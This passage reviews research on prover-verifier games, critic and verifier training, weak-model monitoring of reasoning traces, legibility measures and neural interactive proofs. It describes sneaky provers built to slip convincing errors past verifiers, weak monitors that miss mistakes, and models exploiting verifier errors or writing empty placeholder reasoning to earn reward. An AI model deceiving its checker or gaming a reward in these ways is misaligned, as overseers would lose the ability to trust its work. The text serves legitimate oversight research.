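### Choosing opponents of similar strength

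One round of play raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-checked solutions, from 70.8% to 76.8%. The new generator then played against the new critic, but won only 13.2% of the games. When Chen and colleagues added the results to the training data, the critic's accuracy dropped to 72.0%. They suspect overfitting, and argue that a critic learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats.

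The new generator then fooled the initial critic 32.5% of the time. Retraining the initial critic on the games from both rounds brought accuracy to 77.7%. Kirchner and colleagues had usually kept their game balanced by training the sneaky prover until it caught up.

The evidence for this pairing rule is thin. The paper does not make clear whether the failed run also restarted from the initial critic, so the choice of opponent may not be the only difference between the runs. The second round added only 0.9 points to the first, and with 3,400 test steps, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points. The second-round generator also fooled the initial critic no more often than the first-round generator had (30.3%). Two rounds are too few to tell whether further rounds would keep improving the critic or the generator.

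### What the critic learned to catch

In the tests, the critic sees part of a solution and judges whether the last step shown is correct. Half the steps are correct, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares the critic with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. DeltaBench contains longer solutions from models such as R1.

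| Test | Initial critic | After round 1 | After round 2 | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 75.2% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| DeltaBench | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% | 50.9% |

The distilled model had written the draft critiques for the critic's initial training, so the critic outperformed the model it first learned from. However, the averages obscure a drop in error detection on DeltaBench, from 64.0% to 52.8%, while acceptance of correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. Adversarial training thus made the critic more likely to accept steps in long solutions, including incorrect ones. On PRM800K, both rates improved.

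### Using the critic to guide a solver

Chen and colleagues also used the critic to check each step of a solver's work as it was written. If the critic rejects a step, the solver tries again, up to five times. The solver's weights do not change. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Voting" means sampling five solutions and taking the most common answer.

| Solver | Alone | With critic | Voting | Voting with critic |
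|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Distilled R1 (7B) | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

The critic alone helped about as much as voting, and combining the two worked best. Results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) show a similar pattern but come from only 30 problems. For the Qwen solver, adding the critic to voting raised the score from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. For distilled R1, the critic alone slightly lowered the score, from 53.8% to 52.6%.

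### Adversarial critics as a training signal

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game, in which a generator tries to introduce errors that a critic will miss. The generator gets +1 for an error that fools the critic, 0 for one that the critic catches and −1 for failing to introduce an error. A program checks whether the step is wrong by comparing its numbers, nouns and order of operations with a reference solution. This avoids running a solver many times, but the program could count a valid step as an error if the step takes a different route from the reference.

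Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by their critic scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest rival critic, but a plain average over the five tests and four solvers in their results table gives an advantage of about 2.3 points. For one solver, Gemma-3-27B, the table lists an average advantage of 12.6 points, although the largest on any single test is 6.4.

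Juneja and colleagues also used the finished critic to train a solver, which Chen and colleagues did not do. This raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for correct final answers only. The training rewards the solver for writing steps that the critic accepts, so the solver resembles a helpful prover, but Juneja and colleagues measured only its accuracy.

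The critic still missed a recurring error in which solvers apply a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate, and the critic accepted the step. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely managed to produce such errors, which would have given the critic few chances to learn to catch them.

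*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) gives the deceptive role to the critic instead of the prover. The critic tries to talk the prover out of a correct answer, and the prover learns to ignore it. This training does not directly affect whether others can follow the prover's work.

### Training both sides without an adversary

Other teams train a generator and a verifier together and reward neither for deception. In *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the verifier writes a judgement of each step and of the whole solution. It earns its main reward when its overall judgement correctly identifies the final answer as right or wrong. The generator earns a reward for a correct answer and smaller ones for steps that the verifier approves.

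With a standard learning algorithm, this raised the generator's average on five mathematics tests from 37.0% to 46.1%. The verifier starts out weaker at mathematics than the generator, but the researchers want it to catch up because they expect that if either model is weak, it will hold back the other. In the OpenAI game, by contrast, the verifier was deliberately weak. The weight of the verifier's approval in the generator's training shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, to stop the generator from exploiting the verifier's mistakes, so any pressure to write checkable steps fades as training goes on.

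*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) belongs with this work despite its name. It rewards the reasoner for sound steps that lead to correct answers and the discriminator for detecting errors.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended training to problems without an answer key, which the 2024 game had required. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict those scores. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score while citing flaws that did not exist, so the team trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

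The proof writer then trained on the verifier's scores. Part of its reward, weighted at 0.24, depended on how accurately it graded its own proof, because earlier versions had rated their proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. With extensive search, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

This system comes closest to requiring legibility. The instructions call for an "easy-to-follow" solution, and a proof that omits details gets only half marks. This rule would penalise the missing addition in Kim and Lee's library example. But the rubric measures rigour, and the experts who graded the final proofs assessed their correctness, not how hard they were to follow. The verifier is also no weaker than the prover, since one model ends up both writing and verifying the proofs.

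### Hiding evidence from a model

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea outside mathematics, to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. The trained model is called Arthur, after the verifier in complexity theory. A helper called Merlin hides irrelevant parts of the document, and an adversary called Morgana hides the parts that support the answer. Arthur is not told which of them prepared the text. It learns to answer when the evidence is present and to avoid a wrong answer, usually by declining, when it is missing.

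Merlin and Morgana are procedures, not trained models. They hide each sentence or word in turn, record how Arthur's probabilities change, and use those changes to choose which 60% of the text to mask. Morgana is a kind of sneaky prover, but it can only remove text, not write arguments.

The benefit was largest on HotpotQA, a question set with no unanswerable examples. Among questions that a one-billion-parameter Llama model could answer from the full text, it avoided wrong answers on Morgana's version 35% of the time before training, 26% after ordinary training and 90% after Merlin–Arthur training. Merlin–Arthur training did not reduce accuracy on the full text. On TriviaQA, however, it lowered the same measure from 91% to 85% for Qwen3-4B.

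Deiseroth and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on how much information an answer draws from the document. They combine the completeness error ε_c, the share of failures on Merlin's texts, and the soundness error ε_s, the share of wrong answers on Morgana's, into an effective error:

ε = ε_c + ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

The bound is 1 − H(ε) bits, where H(ε) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands on one side with probability ε. If both error rates are 10%, ε is 0.2 and the bound is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1.

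The formula implies that a weak Morgana makes this bound less cautious, although Parcalabescu states in *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later article that shares the paper's title, that it only makes the bound more cautious. If Morgana finds texts that fool Arthur 10% of the time but a better adversary would manage 30%, the reported bound is 0.28 bits when it should be about 0.07. A better adversary may well exist, because a procedure that ranks sentences one at a time can miss more damaging combinations.

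Parcalabescu also describes a test with 100 questions about a hydrogen pipeline, based on German legal files. Of these, 22 could not be answered from the files. A 30-billion-parameter model with Merlin–Arthur training recognised 20 of the 22 as unanswerable, and the same model without it recognised 11. The test covers one project and each system answered once, but it suggests that a model's learned tendency to decline such questions can carry over to documents unlike those used in training.

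### Better readers and clearer writing

All five systems in the table have a party that checks something, but none of the teams measured legibility.

| Work | Deceptive role | Relative strength of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, alters single steps | Same starting model as the generator; much smaller than one of the three solvers |
| Juneja and colleagues | Yes, alters single steps | Same size as the generator; smaller than all the solvers |
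| *RL Tango* | No | Weaker at first, then trained to catch up |
| Shao and colleagues | No | Same model as the proof writer by the end |
| Deiseroth and colleagues | Yes, hides evidence | No separate prover model to compare |

The ProcessBench solutions in Self-Play Critic were the same in every round, so the critic's rising accuracy reflects a better critic rather than solutions that were easier to check. Testing whether solutions have become easier to check requires keeping the checker fixed while the solutions change, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they gave contractors solutions from successive rounds.

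Guided search changes the text because the solver replaces steps that the critic rejects. The remaining steps may be clearer, or just more acceptable to that critic. Chen and colleagues report only how often the final answer was right, so their results don't show which is true.

When the generator and verifier train together, a rising verifier score is even harder to interpret. The verifier could be learning to follow increasingly strange writing, and its accuracy would then rise while an outside reader's fell. Researchers could check this by giving solutions from before and after training to people or to a verifier not involved in the training. Juneja and colleagues' Gemma solver would be a good test case because it learned from a critic trained against a sneaky opponent and became much more accurate.

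## Measuring whether weaker models can follow a reasoning trace

Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for contractors to check. Kim and Lee did not test how legible their translator's output was, but two other studies from 2026 are more directly relevant to the 2024 finding. Both use language models instead of people as readers, and both examine reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer.

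The first study compares finished models and finds at most a weak link between high accuracy and traces that are hard to follow. The second tracks the same models through training. In its main experiment, traces became less informative on slightly under half of the tasks but improved on competition mathematics.

### Transfer utility

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether a weaker model can use an unfinished reasoning trace. They cut the trace off after every third sentence, give each prefix to the weak model along with the problem, and let it write up to 1,024 more tokens. If it still gives no answer, they prompt it for one.

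First-order transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy across all prefixes, from the shortest to the complete trace. The invented trace below solves Kim and Lee's library problem. For simplicity, the weak model is tested after every sentence.

| Latest sentence shown | Reader's answer |
|---|---|
| The question asks for the total over both days. | 84, wrong |
| People borrowed 42 books yesterday. | 126, wrong |
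| They borrowed 3 × 42 = 126 books today. | 168, right |
| Adding the two days gives 42 + 126 = 168. | 168, right |
| The answer is 168. | 168, right |

The reader answers correctly after three of the five prefixes, so the score is 60%. A trace that stayed vague until its last sentence would score 20%. A trace that opened with "The answer is 168" would probably score 100% without explaining anything.

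The second-order score is meant to expose that kind of shortcut. For each trace, Roytburg and colleagues record how far through it the reader first answers correctly (60% in the example). They sort these points into 50 bins and calculate the entropy, −Σ h(x) log h(x), where h(x) is the share of traces whose first correct answer falls in bin x. Dividing by log 50 puts the score between 0 and 1. With five bins instead of 50, the score would be 0 if every first correct answer fell in one bin, 0.43 if they were split equally between two, and 1 if they were spread evenly over all five.

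Each trace contributes only one point, so the second-order score describes the spread across many traces rather than the steady build-up of information within one. A model would score well if each of its traces made a single large leap, at a different place each time. The score is also strongly negatively correlated with trace length (−0.91), which may be partly due to how the score is calculated. Three sentences are a quarter of a 12-sentence trace but 1% of a 300-sentence one. If the reader can solve a problem from the first prefix, its first success always lands in the first bin for long traces but in various bins for short ones.

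### Accuracy and transfer in twelve models

The study covers 84,396 traces from 12 open models on 7,033 problems: 5,000 competition problems from MATH, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 1,585 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Only traces that reached the right answer count towards the transfer scores.

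Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility, but these seven models from their ranking don't fit that pattern as neatly.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | First-order transfer rank | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 10 |
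| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 1 |

The abstract's description fits OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but not Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, or DeepSeek-R1. The point about efficiency is better supported. Longer traces generally had higher transfer utility (a correlation of +0.68), although Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces and ranked seventh in transfer utility.

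The main statistical evidence is a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility. Much of that correlation comes from pooling 36 points, one for each model on each benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the published scores give correlations of only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. None of these is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 12 models requires a correlation of about −0.59.

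The pooled figure is larger because the benchmarks differ. The models average higher accuracy on MATH than on GPQA (83% versus 50%) but lower transfer utility (45% versus 55%). One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so a weak reader can get some answers right by guessing. The narrow confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces by the same 12 models, so it doesn't indicate how the result would change with other models.

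Two features of the set-up add to the doubt. Roytburg and colleagues capped each response at 8,192 tokens, which may have kept long-winded models from reaching some correct answers. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and scored 29%, barely above guessing. Since long traces also tend to transfer well, the cap alone could create a negative correlation between accuracy and transfer. It is also unclear whether the transfer test used the same problems for every model. The main text restricts the test to problems that every model solved, but the appendix describes using whichever problems each model solved. Under the second rule, QwQ-32B's score on MATH would be based on the 40% of problems it got right, which are probably the easier ones.

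### What the reader takes from a prefix

A model that answers correctly after reading a reasoning trace may have followed the reasoning, copied the answer or already known it. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving reader models progressively longer prefixes of a trace. In one condition the reader had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first.

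On AIME competition problems, readers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the prefix. In 94.5% of the cases where they eventually succeeded, they first did so only once the prefix contained the answer. When readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the answer appeared, so the partial reasoning probably helped. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared even when readers had to answer immediately. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the readers' prior knowledge.

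Roytburg and colleagues reduced the problem by letting their readers continue the reasoning. They also recalculated the scores without any prefix that contained the answer, and Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT. Without this exception, their abstract looks more accurate, because the correlation between accuracy and transfer becomes about −0.5 on MATH and GPQA, though it stays near zero on LSAT. However, the recalculation puts models that state their answer early at a disadvantage, since only their shortest prefixes remain in the average.

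Length is harder to rule out as an explanation for the scores. After Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of the score that length predicts, the new ranking had a correlation with the original of 0.80 on LSAT, but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA. The choice of reader matters less. Phi-3-Mini's and Llama-3.2-1B's rankings of the 12 models had an average correlation of 0.90, and results from the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B closely matched Phi-3-Mini's on a sample of MATH problems.

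### Whether weak monitors catch more mistakes

Oversight requires a weak model to recognise a bad argument, which is different from finishing a good one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked weak models to act as monitors, reading a complete trace and judging whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural mistakes on problems that most of the models failed. To make the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to the conclusion.

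The table shows how strongly a model's transfer utility correlated with the monitor's F1 score on that model's traces. F1 combines recall, the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags, with precision, the share of flagged traces that are wrong.

| Benchmark and type of error | Phi-3-Mini | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | +0.85 | +0.84 | −0.61 |
| MATH, natural | +0.81 | +0.14 | +0.38 |
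| LSAT, inserted | +0.66 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| LSAT, natural | +0.59 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| GPQA, inserted | +0.06 | −0.63 | −0.70 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.71 | −0.35 | −0.46 |

Phi-3-Mini's performance on MATH is the best evidence that transfer utility predicts successful monitoring. It caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural mistakes but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. After controlling for length, the correlations between transfer utility and monitoring success remain fairly high, at +0.75 for inserted errors and +0.58 for natural ones, though the correlation for natural errors is just short of significance. OLMo-3-7B shows the same pattern only for inserted errors. Llama-3.2-1B was no better than chance at judging MATH traces, so its correlations mean little.

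On LSAT, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. For Phi-3-Mini and inserted errors, transfer utility had a correlation of +0.82 with precision and −0.32 with recall. Missed errors are more dangerous than false alarms when the monitor is checking a prover that may be deceptive.

On GPQA, no relationship remains after controlling for length, and all three monitors judged traces only slightly better than chance. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking graduate-level science requires facts that a weak model doesn't know and can't work out from the trace. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the second-highest transfer utility on GPQA, but neither Phi-3-Mini nor OLMo-3-7B flagged any of its natural mistakes.

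### Following one model through training

Even a strong correlation across finished models would not show that training for correctness makes traces harder to follow. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Magistral-Small differ in size, training data, training method and typical trace length, and any of these could explain why one ranks first in transfer and the other last. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after training, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

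Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with small open models in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating matrices, small sudokus and geometry problems, mainly by rewarding correct answers. They used two measures.

*Causal importance* measures whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the trace at every token and calculate how likely the model is to give its final answer from there. They compare each probability with the one after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results. A score near zero means the model's answer was already determined before it wrote any reasoning.

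*Sufficiency* is closer to legibility. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, tries to derive the answer from the trace with the answer removed, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. In the library problem, "42 yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, so add them" would pass because the verifier can reach 168 without seeing the question, while "Add up the books from both days" would fail because it leaves out the numbers.

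Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Training for correct answers therefore neither reliably improved the reasoning nor usually damaged it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended most tasks with low scores on both measures, while sufficiency generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter one. On one type of number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

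Yu and colleagues suspected that many of these tasks do not require written reasoning, and trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning first. On the other tasks, models that reasoned first did better by an average of 18 percentage points. If a model can answer correctly without written reasoning, rewarding correct answers does little to keep its reasoning informative.

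The same training on the hardest MATH problems had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This test is the closest in subject to the 2024 experiment, but it does not reproduce the decline. The weak traces in Yu and colleagues' study shrank into vague plans, whereas the 2024 solutions became long and unintelligible.

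However, reasoning with higher sufficiency can still be unsound. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement on MATH with a problem about the area enclosed by y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), then calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A verifier that follows these steps reaches the right number, so the trace could pass the sufficiency test even though a careful reader should reject it.

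### Rewarding informative traces

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before rewarding correct answers. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Sufficiency ended below 0.1 without examples, at about 0.65 with 64 examples, and at about 0.75 with 512. Accuracy also rose, from around 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

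The second remedy, which needs no examples, adds either sufficiency or causal importance to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The gains in sufficiency remained when Yu and colleagues removed restatements of the question from the traces, so the model had not simply learned to repeat the question.

Some of the resulting traces are still nonsense. When asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a model rewarded for causal importance lists dozens of arbitrary numbers and answers 557. A model rewarded for sufficiency calculates that either alternating pattern takes ten swaps, then answers −1 because the two totals are equal. The measures reward traces that lead to a definite answer, as both of these do.

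*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) used something close to transfer utility as a reward. They cut each solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and rewarded the model if a smaller, frozen model could finish it correctly. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 77.0% on MATH-500 and 14.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76.2% and 11.6% when trained for correctness alone. The abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points on MATH-500 with voting over 64 solutions, but the results table gives 2.0 points for 64 solutions and 3.6 for 16.

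Neither reward clearly reduced accuracy, whereas the 2024 game did. But these rewards are also less demanding, because no sneaky prover searches for convincing mistakes and the smaller model in Lee and colleagues' experiment never has to reject a solution.

### What counts as legible

These studies use related words for different properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate traces from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person could read and follow the text, and separately for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the necessary reasoning.

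| Work | What a legible trace must do | Reader | Are wrong solutions part of the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Let readers accept right solutions and reject convincing wrong ones | Small trained verifier, and people with 45 seconds | Yes, including some written to deceive |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Help a weak model finish the problem | Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | Only in the separate monitor test |
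| Yu and colleagues | Lead to the same answer with or without the question | GPT-4o-mini, chosen as a strong verifier | Not separately, and none written to deceive |
| Emmons and colleagues | Be readable | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standing in for a person | No, only correct answers |

An example from Emmons and colleagues' instructions to the judge shows that a trace can score well on one measure and badly on another. The problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and the trace reads "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." It gets full marks for legibility but only 2 out of 4 for coverage, because it doesn't show where 25 comes from. It would probably do well on transfer utility, since a weak model only has to copy the 5. But it offers little protection against deception, because a trace that computed sqrt(49) = 7 would be just as readable, and a reader who didn't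 know Pythagoras' theorem couldn't tell which was right. A complete explanation in German gets full marks for coverage but none for legibility if the question was in English.

GPT-OSS-120B shows a similar split on real problems. Emmons and colleagues gave its traces 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, while Roytburg and colleagues ranked it 11th of 12 for transfer. The two teams used mostly different problems, but the gap may also be due to which models read the traces. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability determines which steps a trace can omit without lowering its score, and a model with one billion parameters needs more of those steps than Gemini does. All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored above 97% for legibility, so the rating barely distinguishes between current models.

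Traces that are useful to a model can also be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on several kinds of trace and asked people to rate the same traces. Those from DeepSeek-R1 improved the models' accuracy most, but people found them the hardest to understand and the most frustrating. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest for people to understand and helped the models least.

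## Neural Interactive Proofs: when a training game yields a proof system

Soundness has to cover every argument a prover could make, whereas a monitor or a weak reader can only show that a reasoning trace holds up in the cases someone tries. In December 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day at the University of Oxford took a theoretical approach to this problem. They looked for a training game whose stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. Training the networks well enough would then also make the verifier hard to fool.

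"Neural Interactive Proofs" shows that the one-message game from 2021 lacks this property in general, and introduces another game that has it. The new game is much harder to train because its verifier has to do well on its worst input, not just on average.

The running example is a program checker. A strong AI system offers code, and the claim to prove is that the code meets a description written in ordinary language. A weaker, trusted system has to decide whether it does.

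### The general game

Hammond and Adam-Day start from a game broad enough to cover most earlier proposals. Players send messages on channels, and each channel's members can read everything sent on it. A schedule, which may involve chance, determines who can speak on each channel at each step. The game begins with a randomly drawn problem that all the players see. It ends when one verifier sends "accept" or "reject" on its own channel.

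A player's strategy sets the probability of each possible next message, given everything the player has read so far. Each player also has a loss, a number that depends on all the players' strategies and that the player tries to minimize.

The game is a prover–verifier game if it meets four conditions. The deciding verifier's loss must fall whenever its average accuracy rises. The verifiers must do badly when the provers send random messages and so give no real help. Any prover must be able to solve the problem if it makes the decision itself. Finally, the provers' and verifiers' interests must conflict at least some of the time.

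Different schedules and losses give different protocols. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two provers defend rival answers and the verifier picks a winner. In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, a helpful or an unhelpful prover chooses the evidence, much as in Deiseroth and colleagues' work on document retrieval. In the 2021 game, which Hammond and Adam-Day call adp (for "abstract decision problem"), one prover sends one message and the verifier decides.

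### The limits of a single message

Anil and colleagues proved that the verifier-leading equilibria of their game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, assuming that the verifier can choose a deterministic rule that never makes a mistake.

That assumption excludes most of what makes interactive proofs powerful. If a verifier can never accept a false claim, any exchange that ends in acceptance is a certificate that the claim is true. The game therefore covers only NP, the problems with short certificates. The graph protocol, in which the verifier tosses a secret coin and asks a question, does not fit the game.

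Hammond and Adam-Day therefore allow mistakes. They call a proof system valid if its completeness error ε_c and soundness error ε_s add up to less than 1. According to their Proposition 7, once mistakes are possible, being an equilibrium of the one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid. This matters for the 2024 experiment because, as they point out, Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on a version of that game.

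### The counterexample

In the counterexample, the problem is a number x from 0 to 3, and the claim to prove is that x is odd. The prover has three strategies for choosing its message.

| Prover's strategy | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Altered copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper's own table swaps the 0s and 1s in the Parity row, but its formula and its argument both require the version above.

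The verifier picks one of three rules at random, with probabilities it chooses. The first rule accepts messages 1 and 2, the second accepts 0 and 1, and the third accepts every message. Suppose the verifier uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It then accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8, and message 3 never.

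Together with the Parity prover, this verifier forms a valid proof system. The prover always sends 1 for odd numbers, so ε_c is 0. For even numbers, a prover using any of the three strategies has the best chance of deceiving the verifier when it sends 2 for x = 2, which works with probability 5/8. The errors add up to 5/8.

However, the pair is not an equilibrium. The prover's loss is the average negative logarithm of the acceptance probability. If x is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 20% each and 3 with probability 40%, the loss is about 0.39 for Parity and 0.29 for Altered copy, which gets x = 2 accepted more often. The prover would switch to Altered copy, so a valid system need not be an equilibrium.

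This half of the result is less damaging than it sounds. The system is still valid after the switch, and Parity fails only because it does not exploit the verifier's errors as fully as it could, which will often be true of an honest prover.

The more worrying claim is that an equilibrium can be invalid, but the published calculation for it is wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day say that the prover plays Copy at equilibrium. Copy and Altered copy differ only when x is 3. Copy then sends 3, which only the "accept everything" rule accepts, while Altered copy sends 1, which all three rules accept. A prover that replies optimally would therefore choose Copy only if the verifier always accepted everything. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the verifier might reject message 1.

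With these mistakes corrected, the equilibrium verifier chooses between "accept 1 and 2" and "accept 0 and 1" with equal probability. It never rejects an odd number and accepts an even one at most half the time, so this equilibrium is valid. The counterexample also does not let the prover send message 1 when x is 0. The 2021 game lets a prover send the same message for every problem, and a prover that always sent 1 would fool this verifier every time.

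A simpler example shows that the proposition is still right. Suppose there are three possible claims, where A is true and comes up 60% of the time, B is true and comes up 20% of the time, and C is false and comes up the remaining 20%. The verifier can mix the rules "accept only A", "accept only B", "accept everything" and "reject everything". In the one-message game, the verifier's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right decision.

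| Verifier's mix | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts C | ε_c + ε_s | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half "only A", half "only B" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Half "only A", half "everything" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.28 |

The mix of "only A" and "only B" is valid, because the verifier never accepts the false claim and accepts each true one half the time. The mix of "only A" and "everything" has the lowest average loss of any mix, so it is the equilibrium. It is not valid, because the verifier accepts the true claim B and the false claim C equally often. Claim A is so common that the verifier does best by always accepting it, even though it then can't distinguish B from C. These rules ignore the prover's message, but the numbers would be the same if "only A" and "only B" also required a message that the prover could always send.

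### Several rounds and worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day call their replacement a neural interactive proof (nip). One prover and one verifier take turns on a shared channel, so the verifier can send queries, respond to the answers and stop once it can decide. It can also keep its coin tosses private, as the graph protocol requires.

The losses change too. Let ℓ(σ, x) be the probability that the verifier decides wrongly on problem x when the players use strategies σ. The worst-case loss L^WC is the largest value of ℓ over a set of problems, however rare the worst problem is. The protocol takes this maximum separately for true claims (y = 1) and false ones (y = 0):

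Prover's loss = L^WC(σ | y = 1) − L^WC(σ | y = 0)

Verifier's loss = L^WC(σ | y = 1) + L^WC(σ | y = 0)

The maximum over true claims is the completeness error, and the maximum over false claims is the error that the current prover can cause. Both players benefit when the verifier accepts a true claim, but on false claims the prover gains exactly what the verifier loses. In the example with claims A, B and C, the valid mix now has the lower loss (0.5 against 1.0), so giving up on B would not lower the verifier's loss.

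Average error and worst-case error can rank verifiers in opposite orders. For example, three verifiers might check 1,000 programs, half of them correct and half faulty. The first is right about every program except one faulty one, which the prover can always get it to accept. The second has a 10% chance of being wrong about any program, independently on each run. The third accepts every program.

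| Verifier | Average error | ε_c | ε_s | Verifier's nip loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fooled by one program | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time on each program | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Accepts everything | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier with one blind spot has a hundredth of the average error of the one that errs 10% of the time, but a prover that can choose which program to submit will submit the one that always gets through. Repeating the check does not help, because the verifier makes the same mistake every time. If the other verifier runs the check 11 times and takes the majority verdict, its chance of being wrong falls to about 0.03% on every program, below the average error of the verifier with the blind spot.

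The table also shows that the loss is crude. A verifier with one blind spot scores no better than one that accepts everything, so training does not reward the first verifier for the 499 faulty programs it catches. The loss also conflicts with the general definition of a prover–verifier game, which requires the verifier's loss to fall whenever its average accuracy rises, so a strict reading of that definition excludes nip.

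### Theorem 8

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies in the nip game is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

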